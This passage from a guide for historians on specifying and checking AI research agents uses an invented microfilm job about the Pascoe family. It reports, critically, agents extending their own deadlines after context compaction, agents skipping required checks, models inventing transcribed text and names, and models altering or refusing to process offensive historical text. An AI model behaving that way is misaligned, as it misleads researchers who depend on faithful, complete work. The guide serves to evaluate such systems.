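A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The instructions, the conversation, the documents and the model's own output all have to fit in it. Ferrara puts the largest current windows at millions of tokens and says that performance gets worse well before the window is full. If each frame of the microfilm took up only 500 tokens, the whole film would come to 20 million.

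Harnesses usually deal with this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary from which the agent continues. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that this allows Codex to work over many steps. But a summary leaves things out, and the user may not know what. Ferrara warns that a model may stop reliably applying a definition given twenty messages earlier, and that the format of its tables may become inconsistent. In the microfilm job, the summary might keep "find documents about the Pascoes" and lose the rule about the *Marigold*. The agent would then reject letters that it would have accepted on reel 1.

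Another method is to clear the context window completely and start a new agent with a handover file. Anthropic needed these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work when it seemed to be near its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer went back to compaction. After a reset, the new agent has no memory of the earlier work, which a software practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) calls "amnesia", so it depends entirely on the handover file.

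In both cases, the remedy is to keep the instructions outside the conversation. Many harnesses read a project file, often named AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Ferrara recommends using it for the project's context, its rules and the main decisions so far. The definition of a Pascoe document belongs in this file. In Codex, at least, a goal is the wrong place for the definition because OpenAI attaches each goal to a single conversation, and it doesn't carry over to new ones.

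The agent also needs a progress log, which changes as it works. AI Engineer (2026) describes an Anthropic pattern from November 2025 in which a first agent turns a request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests, along with a progress file and a start-up script. For the microfilm, the equivalent would be a list of the 40 reels with the status of each, the last completed frame, and every decision the historian has made since the start. The specification should require the agent to reread both files before each reel, which takes very little work compared with reading 1,000 frames.

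### Pilot runs

Few people can write a good definition without seeing how it fails. Ferrara recommends running the task on a small representative sample, inspecting the output, comparing it with answers people produced by hand, and revising the definition before the full run.

The historian could pilot the microfilm job on 25 consecutive frames from each of the 40 reels rather than on reel 1 alone. Both samples have 1,000 frames, but reel 1 may contain only one clerk's handwriting and one kind of record. If only one frame in 200 concerns the family, the sample from all 40 reels will contain about five relevant frames. It would be worth adding some frames that the historian already knows to be relevant, and some about the Truro Pascoes.

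The historian then goes through the agent's mistakes and decides whether each one came from the agent or from the definition. Suppose the agent rejects a bill of lading (a receipt for cargo) because it names the *Marigold*'s captain but not the ship. If a colleague with the same instructions would also have rejected it, the definition needs another clause. After a few rounds, the historian should test the final version on fresh pages, because the wording has been adjusted to fit the old ones.

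A pilot also helps estimate the cost. Ferrara calculates that sending all 20 million pages of one American newspaper collection to GPT-5.5 would cost more than $600,000. For his own study of attitudes to Chinese immigrants in 1882, he first searched 524,458 pages for relevant words and sent only the 11,011 that contained them to a model. A word search misses misspelled terms, so he advises checking a random sample to estimate how many pages are lost.

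### Agents that chose their own research question

The wording of the scope can matter more than everything else in a specification. The clearest example is *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026), in which agents chose what to study, did the research on a laptop and wrote it up.

Fujimura gave the research agent an instruction document of about 7,300 words. It fixed almost everything except the topic:

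- The agent had 12 hours to produce a draft and two more to respond to a review by another model.
- It could use 10 gigabytes of storage and run two experiments at a time, for up to 30 minutes each.
- It had to keep records of its plans, claims and evidence, follow rules on privacy and security, and submit negative results as they were.
- A hint pointed it towards societal problems that it could study with open data.

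A separate document of about 2,400 words set out a procedure for choosing the question. The agent had to write at least twelve candidates beyond its first ideas, check each for six known faults, have another model criticize the best five, and then choose one.

A person approved the instructions for each run and set up access to the models. The person would also have decided on any requests for permission, but the agents made none.

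Fujimura had revised the instructions for each of 13 earlier runs. The first version gave no field or procedure, and the agent considered two questions and finished in about 12 minutes of its three-hour limit. Later versions set the field to computer science. In one of those runs, seven of the 15 candidate questions were about storage, caching and similar constraints, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates in the next run were about such problems. Fujimura also changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift.

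After a further pilot run, Fujimura froze the instructions and registered a plan to report every run from then on. If the wording had kept changing, readers couldn't have told whether five papers came from one system or whether Fujimura had adjusted the instructions until the results looked good. The instructions stayed the same, but after seeing three results Fujimura changed the plan, counting the pilot as one of the five runs and cancelling the last one. The paper discloses this as a deviation.

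All five runs produced a finished paper without any advice on the research. The questions were respectable but similar. Four of the five used the same recent kind of satellite data, probably because the procedure required a new technology with public outputs and public data to check them against. Two models from other companies reviewed the papers. One rated all five good enough for a workshop, and the other gave less certain ratings. Both rated the papers low on novelty, generality and clarity. No human experts reviewed them, so the study is better evidence that agents can finish such a job than that the papers are worth reading.

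In three of the runs, after the harness compacted the conversation into a summary, the agent mistook an old message to resume work for a new one and extended its own deadline. The extensions were under five minutes, but an agent could lose track of a definition in the same way. A deadline should therefore be written in a file as a date and time, not given as a number of hours for the agent to count.

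For the microfilm job, the historian should also freeze the specification after the pilot. If reels 1 to 20 and reels 21 to 40 used different definitions, a fall in the number of Pascoe letters might reflect the new wording rather than a change in the family's trade. If a change to the specification can't wait, the historian should give it a new version number and have the finished reels processed again.

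### Procedure or outcome

A specification can prescribe how to do the work or only describe the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both lean towards describing the result. In Anthropic's harness, one agent expanded a short request into a full plan for the others. The engineer told it to leave out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on the plan. OpenAI advises setting the standard for completion and letting the agent choose its next action. Agents often learn something during the job that the user didn't know at the start, for example that half the reels are out of order, and a rigid procedure could stop them from using it.

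Anthropic's test gives this approach some support. Given the same one-sentence request for a game-making program, a single agent built a program whose games didn't respond to the player, while the harness with a planner and a tester built one that worked. But this was only one comparison, the harness cost over 20 times as much, and the tester may have mattered more than the style of the plan.

Specifying an outcome is useful only if someone can tell whether the agent has reached it, which is the argument for prescribing a procedure. A programmer can check a program by running it, but a selection of documents doesn't show what is missing from it, so most of the evidence that it is complete comes from how the agent searched. Prescribing a method also makes results comparable, because the agent treats reel 40 the same way as reel 1.

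However, a written procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Nothing in Fujimura's system enforced the six checks on each question, and one agent kept a question even though it had noted that researchers could have studied the mathematics before the new technology existed. In another run, the agent wrote a rule for interpreting its results but didn't apply it in the draft's summary, an omission that a reviewing model caught.

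For users who have done a similar job before, it may matter little whether they adapt the earlier prompt or a step-by-step diagram of the earlier job. In a study with 20 participants, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, found that the two methods led to similar success rates and took similar amounts of time on a follow-up task.

It seems sensible to specify the procedure wherever a mistake wouldn't show in the output, and only the outcome elsewhere. For the Pascoes, that means requiring the agent to open every frame, record every rejection, follow the rules of evidence and stay within its permissions. The agent can choose how to enlarge a faded page or which program to use for the table, because the historian can check the result against the image.

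### A complete specification

In this version of the invented job, the archive has approved the AI service and the historian has already run a pilot. The examples and the pass marks for accuracy belong in separate files.

> **Purpose:** Find out whom the Pascoes of Falmouth traded with, 1780–1800, for a journal article. Missing a relevant document is worse than including an irrelevant one.  
> **Sources:** Open every frame of reels 1–40 in the original scans. Use nothing else.  
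> **Include:** Documents from 1780–1800 that name a Falmouth Pascoe (also Pasco, Paskoe), their firm, or the *Marigold* or its captain. Exclude the Truro Pascoes.  
> **Uncertain:** If you can't tell the family or date from the page, mark the document "uncertain" and say why.  
> **Outputs, reel by reel:** (1) a list of all frames, marked yes, no, uncertain or unreadable; (2) a transcription of each "yes" or "uncertain" document; (3) a table with one row per document: date written, date received, place, people. After I approve the table, list your claims with their sources, then write a 3,000-word report.  
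> **Evidence:** Give the reel and frame for everything. Keep original spelling. Mark illegible words. Enter "not stated" for missing facts. Label inferences.  
> **Permissions:** Read the scans. Write only to the results folder. Send nothing to other services.  
> **Memory:** Before each reel, reread this file and the progress log. Update the log afterwards.  
> **Ask:** Stop and ask if a reel won't open or if a question not covered by these rules comes up on more than ten pages. List other doubts and continue.  
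> **Finished:** The list has 40,000 rows, every "yes" or "uncertain" document has a transcription and table row, and every claim in the report has a source. Print the counts. If you can't finish, report what is missing and why.

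## Deciding in advance what counts as good enough

An agent can meet the stopping condition in its specification and still do the job badly. For example, the page list may have all 40,000 rows while a third of the dates in the table are wrong. The historian therefore also needs acceptance criteria, the conditions an output must meet before anyone uses it.

When a question has a right answer, the historian can use a reference set, which is a sample of items that people answer by hand without showing the agent their answers. Comparing the agent's answers with theirs gives an error rate. This works for the date on a letter, or for whether a frame mentions the *Marigold*. A report on the Pascoes' trade has no single correct version, so it needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria that can each be checked separately, often with weights.

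### Why the criteria come before the output

A historian who has waited six days for a table and finds that 91% of its dates are right may then decide that 90% is good enough. Seeing the agent's output can also bias the reference answers, because someone who has read the agent's version of a smudged word is more likely to see that word on the page.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected rubrics for 1,147 pairs of AI answers. To keep the answers from influencing the criteria, they showed annotators only the instructions. In many pairs the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and those features could easily have influenced anyone who wrote the criteria after reading the answers.

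A rubric written in advance can miss faults that people think of only once they see them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open scientific problems, gives an idea of how much such rubrics miss. Its rubrics existed before the scientists had seen any AI-written paper. They led to the same verdict as the scientist in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the direction the scientist set. They covered about 97% of the major weaknesses that experts found as reviewers, and the verdicts agreed on 80% of those. On scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 89% and agreement to 69%, and the rubrics missed the most in the papers that experts criticized most.

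An advance rubric therefore works well for checking conditions the historian can state, but the historian still has to judge whether the argument is any good. The historian should use the pilot run to look for unforeseen faults and add checks for them to the rubric, which should then stay fixed. The historian can still reject a report for a fault that nobody foresaw, but shouldn't lower the standard to accept a report.

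### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Ferrara recommends comparing the model's output with a sample that two trained assistants have coded independently. How often the two assistants disagree shows how hard the task is. If two historians often disagree about which letters concern the Pascoes, it makes little sense to demand that the agent agree with one of them 98% of the time.

Simple agreement can be misleading because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

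κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 100 frames. Each marks 20 as relevant, and 15 of those are the same. They also agree that 75 frames are irrelevant, so they agree on 90%. If each had marked 20% of the frames at random, they would both have said "relevant" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and "irrelevant" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, agreeing on 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

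Now suppose each marks only five frames as relevant, with no overlap. They still agree on 90 frames, all irrelevant, but chance agreement is now 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. Despite agreeing on 90% of the frames, they have no shared idea of what a relevant frame is.

Experienced people often disagree. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged the same 4,052 items, deciding for each item whether a report met a particular criterion. Pairs of analysts agreed on 81% of the items on average, with a kappa of 0.62.

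The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, then settle any disagreements, with a third person if necessary. Some disagreements will be slips, but others will show that the definition needs another clause, for example if only one coder counted letters the *Marigold*'s captain wrote about his own affairs.

A high kappa doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In Ferrara's example, the members of an all-male team coding gender discrimination in historical texts may bring the same bias to every item. He also warns against relying on published answers, since a model may have seen them in training. The historian can avoid that problem by coding a sample and not publishing it until the study is over.

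### Random and stratified samples

A random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, so its error rate is a fair estimate of the rate in the whole collection. But most of the sampled items will be easy for the agent to get right. A stratified sample divides the collection into groups and takes more items from the difficult groups.

Suppose 90% of the Pascoe documents are clear and 10% are badly faded. A random sample of 100 would include about ten faded documents, too few to show much. The historian instead takes 50 of each, and the agent gets the date right on 49 of the clear documents and 40 of the faded ones. The raw total, 89 of 100, understates the agent's accuracy because faded documents make up half the sample but only a tenth of the collection. Weighting each group by its real share gives

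0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962,

or about 96%. The historian also learns that one faded date in five is wrong. Ferrara suggests a random sample as the baseline, with a second, stratified one for the hard cases.

Stratifying matters even more when the items of interest are rare. In Ferrara's example, one newspaper page in a thousand reports a lynching, so a program that labels every page irrelevant is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the lynching reports. He therefore recommends reporting precision (the share of selected items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that were selected) alongside accuracy.

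### How many items to code

If the agent gets 95 of 100 randomly chosen dates right, its accuracy on the whole table could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means the method used to calculate it should capture the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 samples.

| Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
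| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| 380 of 400 | 92% to 97% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93% to 96% |

These figures use the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. The simpler textbook formula, based on the bell curve, fails on small samples. If all 100 answers are right, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for this reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for right-or-wrong items, after comparing several methods on simulated and real test results.

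A sample with no errors suggests an error rate of no more than about three divided by the number of items, which is 1% for a sample of 300 and 3% for a sample of 100. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 items without an error would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more cautious and puts the upper limit at 1.3% for 300 items. In a collection of 40,000 frames, an error rate of 1% would still mean 400 frames with errors.

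Ferrara passes on advice from researchers who built a tool for classifying historical occupations, which is to code at least 100 items by hand and report the accuracy. That is a sensible minimum for a common kind of item, such as the dates in the table. It is too few in several situations that the microfilm job is likely to meet:

- The items are rare. If one frame in 200 concerns the family, a random sample of 100 frames has a 61% chance of containing none at all.
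- The result has to clear a mark close to the agent's real accuracy. A score of 95 out of 100 can't show that accuracy is above 90%, because the interval goes down to 89%.
- The historian wants to compare reels. A hundred items spread over 40 reels is two or three per reel.
- The items aren't independent. A hundred names from one customs list in one clerk's handwriting may all be right or wrong for the same reason, so they carry much less information than a hundred names from different documents.

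### Keeping some items back

Researchers often use the same hand-coded sample to choose the best prompt and to report its accuracy, which Ferrara calls circular. Suppose ten prompts are all truly 90% accurate and the historian tries each on the same 100 items. By luck alone, the best score will probably be about 94 or 95. Reporting that score would cut the apparent error rate by almost half, even though the chosen prompt is no better than the others. The same happens when the historian compares models, and it is the reason for testing the pilot's final definition on fresh pages.

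The historian can avoid this by dividing the sample before starting. With 300 coded documents, the historian might use 100 to improve the instructions and set aside the other 200 until the instructions are final. If the historian then revises the instructions to fix a fault found in those 200, testing the new version requires a fresh set of coded documents.

### Writing criteria that people can check

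"The report is well sourced and balanced" is a poor criterion because it combines two conditions and defines neither. Zhang and colleagues required each line of a rubric to contain exactly one condition with a yes-or-no answer, and used two to ten lines per task. The criterion above could be split into "Every paragraph of findings cites at least one document" and "The report describes the evidence against its main conclusion." Some conditions are only implied by the task, as in their example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs places to rest even if nobody asked for them.

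Criteria shouldn't overlap either, or a report will lose marks twice for one fault. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed the draft criteria to remove overlaps and look for gaps before anyone used them.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are essential to an adequate answer, and those with lower positive weights are desirable extras. Negative weights penalize faults such as false statements or padding. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. A report that meets criteria weighted 5 and 3, misses one weighted 2 and contains a fault weighted −4 scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%.

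They also allowed half marks for partly met criteria, but these were hard to apply consistently. Agreement between human and model graders, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.55 with half marks and between 0.72 and 0.76 with a plain yes or no. Some of that gain is automatic, since it is easier to agree on two options than on three. These figures are for criteria that included short examples; without them, yes-or-no agreement was one to three points lower.

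A weighted total can hide a serious error. If the positive weights add up to 80, an invented quotation with a penalty of −5 lowers the score by only about six percentage points, so a fluent report could easily still score well. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria from optional ones because a total of 60% can mean either dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. A few criteria should go further, so that violating any one of them fails the whole report, whatever its total.

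### Criteria from experts, standards and published reports

ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, shows how much work it takes for people to write all the questions and criteria themselves. For each of 101 research questions, one person drafted the question and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. This produced 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and knew the subjects they chose, but they weren't specialists in each one.

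The agreement figures above come from nine people who judged 303 reports to test the rubrics. The best system in 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7%. Almost half of the failures involved unstated requirements or combining evidence from several sources.

Scores have risen since. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives overall scores of 79.8% for LongCat's own system, 74.2% for ChatGPT, 72.9% for Claude and 64.9% for Gemini. These are the developer's figures. On citation quality, which a historian would care about, Claude scored higher than LongCat, with 67.3% against 65.0%.

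In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 80 sets of existing guidelines on research and report writing from 20 fields, and a panel of experts condensed them into seven dimensions of quality, 25 sub-dimensions and 101 items. The same 101 items apply to all 50 report tasks. For each task, a specialist also wrote guidance on what an adequate report had to contain.

Han and colleagues then had two experts rate each of 45 reports and compared their ratings with those of five AI graders. When the graders gave only an overall impression, the correlation with the experts was 0.63. It was 0.64 with the dimensions and the 101 items, and 0.73 with the specialists' guidance. The correlation between the experts themselves was 0.81. A long list of general criteria evidently adds little for a grader who doesn't know the subject. For the Pascoes, "the report separates cargo the family owned from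 cargo it only carried" is a more useful criterion than "the analysis is logically complete."

The best system in DEER averaged 6.6 out of 10, though the models date from around the end of 2025. Systems did well on structure and style but less well on fulfilling the request. They scored lower in history and physics than in AI, engineering or psychology.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from published expert reports. Wang and colleagues used AI models to extract the questions answered in 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions, then grouped the reports into 99 types. A question answered in most reports of a type became a consensus question. Less common questions that showed analytical depth counted double. Wang and colleagues fixed these weights before they looked at any system's results. They divided the 921 questions into 8,160 yes-or-no checks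 and specified faults that set part of the score to zero, such as comparing a company with an industry average when the question calls for named competitors.

A typical report covered only about half of the questions for its type, while ten reports together covered 96%. A rubric modeled on one admired article could therefore miss many questions. DeepResearchBench II, another test in the LongCat report, takes its criteria from individual expert articles. If history resembles finance here, the historian should read several good studies of merchant families and note which questions recur.

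The best system on RubricAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 with one AI grader and 50.6 with another. The weak point is the human check, in which one author made 300 decisions without seeing the graders' answers and agreed with one grader on 74% of them (kappa 0.49) and with the other on 72% (kappa 0.43). The sample contained more disputed cases than usual, which lowers these figures, but no independent expert took part. RubricAtlas also measures only whether an analysis is present, not whether it is correct, so a complete report full of false statements could score well.

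### Should a model write the rubric?

Sharma and colleagues argue that having a model write the criteria, to save some of the 28 hours each question takes, would be circular. If the model that writes the Pascoe report omits marine insurance, it will probably omit it from the rubric too, and the report will get full marks. They also think human review of a model's draft is not enough, because the draft may anchor the reviewers' judgment. When they had a model expand and rephrase their own criteria, agreement between human and AI graders fell by about 20 points.

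Zhang and colleagues measured a similar gap. AI graders that used human-written rubrics picked the better of two answers about 27 percentage points more often than graders that wrote their own. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so the gap on ordinary work is probably smaller. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), argues that a bad model-written rubric can be worse than having none, and reports that rubrics from different models differ widely.

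A model can draw criteria from documents instead of inventing them from the question alone. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. A model splits a broad topic into narrower questions and keeps only those it can answer from documents it has retrieved. The narrowest questions become criteria, with each factual one linked to its evidence, and the model writes the research question last, to fit them. A second model then checks the result and keeps, corrects or discards it. This makes each factual criterion traceable, but it doesn't make the criterion important, and the rubric can't include evidence that the search missed. Zhu and colleagues also built the method for training models. A historian who wanted to use it would already have a question and couldn't rewrite it to suit the documents.

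Newer results are more favourable to generated rubrics. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores reports against criteria that a model generated from evidence. For 72 reports on 12 topics, its scores had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the ratings of three experts, where 1 would mean the same order. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), experts guide the generator, and its rubrics tracked expert scoring at least as closely as any other generator's on three sets of financial questions. Other generators named most of the experts' criteria but left out the correct values. The criterion "gives the date of the *Marigold*'s first voyage" has the same fault, because a report can satisfy it with any date. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues trained a generator on experts' choices between pairs of reports, which are easier to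 collect than written criteria.

These results show that generated rubrics can rank reports much as experts do, which is what a developer with thousands of reports needs. They are weaker evidence that every line of a given rubric is right, and a historian with one report depends on every line. Generating the rubric also saves little time for a single report, because writing ten lines takes perhaps an afternoon. It seems best for the historian to write the lines first, then ask a different model from the one doing the job what is missing, and accept a suggestion only if the sources support it.

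### Setting the pass mark from the use

How accurate data needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do in its intended use. In a search index, a misread name makes a reader miss one document or open an irrelevant one. The same misreading in a quotation means that the historian publishes a misquotation. If each transcribed passage has a 98% chance of being exact, the transcriptions are good enough for an index. But if an article quotes 60 of those passages, the chance that all of them are exact is 0.98 to the power 60, or about 30%.

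Ferrara applies the same reasoning to the stages of a job. A first pass that filters pages should have high recall, because the pages it drops never reach later stages. The final selection needs high precision, so that false cases don't dilute the data.

The marks below are examples for the invented job, not established standards.

| Use | Effect of an error | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable index of names | A reader misses a document | Accuracy above 90% |
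| Chart of letters per year | The trend may be false if errors cluster | Accuracy of the year above 95%, with no group of reels much worse |
| Claim that rests on one document | The claim fails | A person has read the document |
| Quotation | False words in print | Every quotation matches the page image |

For the index and the chart, the lower end of the score's confidence interval should be above the mark, not just the score itself. The agent would need 96 correct answers out of 100 to pass the 90% mark, and 389 out of 400 to pass the 95% mark. Sampling isn't enough for quotations, but there are few enough that someone can check them all.

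The historian should also decide beforehand what to do if the output fails. A table that isn't accurate enough for the chart may still make a good index, and if the errors are all on two faded reels, redoing those reels by hand may be enough.

### A rubric for the Pascoe report

The rubric below follows the specification for the invented job, except for line 7. I added that comparison because a historian would expect it in a study that covers twenty years.

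| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every quotation matches the page image word for word | Must pass |
| 2 | Every reel and frame reference leads to the document described | Must pass |
| 3 | No claim about the Falmouth family rests on a document about the Truro family | Must pass |
| 4 | The report covers the three trading partners who appear most often in the checked table | 5 |
| 5 | It explains how it ranks partners by importance, e.g. by number of documents | 3 |
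| 6 | It labels every inference as an inference | 4 |
| 7 | It compares the trade of the 1780s with that of the 1790s | 3 |
| 8 | It describes the evidence against its main conclusion, or states that there is none | 3 |
| 9 | It gives the number of unreadable frames and uncertain documents | 4 |
| 10 | It makes the same point at length in more than one place | −2 |

To pass, the report must meet lines 1 to 3 and every line weighted 4 or 5, and score at least 75% of the 22 available points. A report that leaves out the comparison of decades and repeats itself gets 17 points, or 77%, and passes. A report that earns all 22 points but misquotes one letter fails until someone corrects the quotation.

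## Checking transcriptions and extracted data

Most tests of transcription software report a character error rate (CER). To calculate it, one counts the fewest single-character substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the transcription from the correct text, then divides by the number of characters in the correct text (N):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with whole words. Suppose a line in the invented Pascoe papers reads "Paid Jn Pascoe £48 for 12 casks, 3 May 1788". That is 43 characters including spaces, or ten words. Two programs transcribe it:

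| Program | Transcription | Errors | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pald Jn Pascoe £48 fr 12 caskss, 3 May 1788 | One substitution, one deletion, one insertion | 3/43 = 7.0% | 3/10 = 30% |
| B | Paid Jn Pascoe £43 for 12 casks, 3 May 1783 | Two substitutions | 2/43 = 4.7% | 2/10 = 20% |

Program B scores better, but its line is less useful to a historian because it has the wrong sum and year, and nothing in it looks odd. Anyone can correct Program A's line without opening the page image.

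The score also depends on what counts as an error. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries describes testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on about 10,000 words of English-language records from the 18th and 19th centuries. When he counted every difference, the CER was 1.67% and the WER was 4.42%. When he ignored capital letters and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents, the rates for the same transcriptions fell to 0.69% and 1.33%. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if both studies counted errors the same way.

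### Plausible mistakes

Older optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies letters mainly by their shapes, and its mistakes are often easy to spot. Cameron Blevins's *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, about extracting railway mail times from printed tables, gives the example of OCR turning Montpelier, Vermont, into "lontpeller". A language model can use the Vermont heading to work out the name, but relying on likely words can also lead it to write one that isn't on the page.

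Wrong numbers were already hard to spot in OCR output. In Blevins's example, OCR also gives the time from Montpelier to New York as 18 hours instead of 13. With a language model, wrong names and words can be just as hard to spot.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, looked for such mistakes in transcriptions of 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The archive is sensitive, so they tested only programs that run locally. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.72%, against 11.86% for the OCR program Tesseract. But when they read the transcriptions, they found several kinds of error that barely affected the rates:

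- Models replaced people's names with other people's names, and countries with other countries, usually where the page was clearly legible.
- They added names to lists of names.
- On patches with no readable text, most models wrote plausible words, although the prompt told them to mark such patches as illegible.
- They corrected some of the original misspellings and left others, although the prompt told them to keep the spelling.

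Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so how often they occur is unknown. Even one could matter to the Pascoe study, since an extra name in a list of customers would give the family a trading partner who never existed.

The average can also mislead. Qwen's mean CER was 11.17%, more than six times its median, because it transcribed most pages almost perfectly but failed badly on a few. On such pages, models left out large parts of the text or got stuck repeating the same output, often at a long row of dots. The worst pages are worth checking as well as the average.

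A model can invent text even if it is more accurate than people overall. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed printed German patent entries more accurately than research assistants in 27 of 41 files, but it invented part of one patent's title.

Making context less helpful is one way to test whether a model is reading or guessing. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests seven models this way by changing the order of characters and words in historical texts. A historian could learn some of the same things by adding a few pages with rare names and unusual spellings to the reference set.

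### Error rates for handwriting in 2026

Humphries's strict character error rate of 1.67% is close to the 1% he says professional transcription services guarantee on legible text. Even by his looser count, about three words per page were wrong. His documents were also fairly recent and in English.

Results on other material are worse. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that no ready-made model could produce a useful transcription of its medieval court records. A system trained for the purpose had a WER of 18%, which fell to 12% after Gemini 3 Pro corrected its output. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages. On ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, the CER was 5.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.8% for GPT-5.1. One small Mistral model reached 904%, since the CER can exceed 100%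 when a model inserts far more text than the page contains. In *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of 18 models on handwritten text, tables and formulas, the best score was 71.85%.

Newer models may do better, and published rates soon apply to models that are no longer available. According to one of Humphries's readers, Google has already shut down the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries used as his baseline. This is a good reason to follow Boillet and colleagues' advice to choose a model by testing it on data that matches the documents in question.

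*Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow*, from the University of New Mexico, describes how one researcher transcribes whole registers of the 14th-century Aragonese chancery. Claude Code downloads each page image from a Spanish government website, sends it to both Gemini and Claude, merges their transcriptions, and saves the result as text. A 300-page register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75, or 25 cents a page. The researcher considers the text good enough to search for documents but not to cite, and says that the dates in particular are still inconsistent. The project has no published error rate. A historian could search the text for a name and then read the original page before citing it.

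### Catalogue records and linked people

Extracting data from a document can add errors that the transcription doesn't have. Moutran, Murphy and colleagues at the University of Texas tested seven models on 14 pages of an old architecture magazine (*Assessing Large Language Models*, 2025). The models transcribed the text or corrected an existing transcription, summarized the content, listed the people, places and organizations named, and assigned subject headings. Team members scored the results from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had produced them.

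GPT-4o scored 3.80 for transcribing the page images but 2.35 for assigning subject headings, the weakest task overall. Subject headings have to match the Library of Congress's list exactly, so a heading can have the right meaning and still be wrong. A program can catch an invented heading by looking it up in the list, but this check won't catch a real heading that doesn't fit the page.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced a racist slur in an advertisement with a neutral word while correcting a transcription. Two other models refused to process the page. In either case, a historian who searched for the original word wouldn't find the advertisement. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may handle such pages differently. Still, if the collection contains offensive language, it would be worth including some in the reference set.

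In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) checked 140 catalogue records that ChatGPT 4o had written for the archive of 4-H, an American youth organization. The records averaged 14 elements each, such as title, creator and date, and about 70% of the elements were accurate. ChatGPT often took the date from the filename, which sometimes gave the date of the scan. One record accurately described ChatGPT's transcription, but ChatGPT had invented the transcription. Anyone checking that record against the transcription would have found nothing wrong, so the historian should check the Pascoe table against the page images.

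When ChatGPT entered "unknown", it was correct about 81% of the time on average, so these entries were somewhat more reliable than its entries in general. The researchers deliberately used informal prompts and gave ChatGPT no information about the collection, so a detailed specification would probably produce better records.

Linking is another kind of extraction, in which the model decides whether two records refer to the same person. Ferrara used models to link the records of 10,000 Connecticut men between the 1900 and 1910 censuses. He couldn't upload the men's names, so the models had to use details such as age, birthplace and household. He compared the models' links with those of IPUMS, a project that publishes census data.

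| Method | Links that agree with IPUMS |
|---|---|
| Simple match on ten fields | 4% |
| Claude in a chat window | 43% |
| ChatGPT in a chat window | 51% |
| Codex | 57% |
| Claude Code | 62% |

These are good results without names, but Ferrara doesn't report how many wrong links the models made, so the figures are closer to recall than precision. If Claude Code had linked every man to somebody, 38% of its links would have been wrong. The reference links aren't certain either, because links from the Census Tree, another established project, match only 93% of them. For the Pascoes, the historian would need a set of hand-made links that includes some pairs of different people with the same name.

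### Format and range tests

The cheapest checks should come first, because a program can run them on every row. In the Pascoe table, it can look for:

- dates that don't exist or fall outside 1780 to 1800
- reel and frame numbers that don't exist
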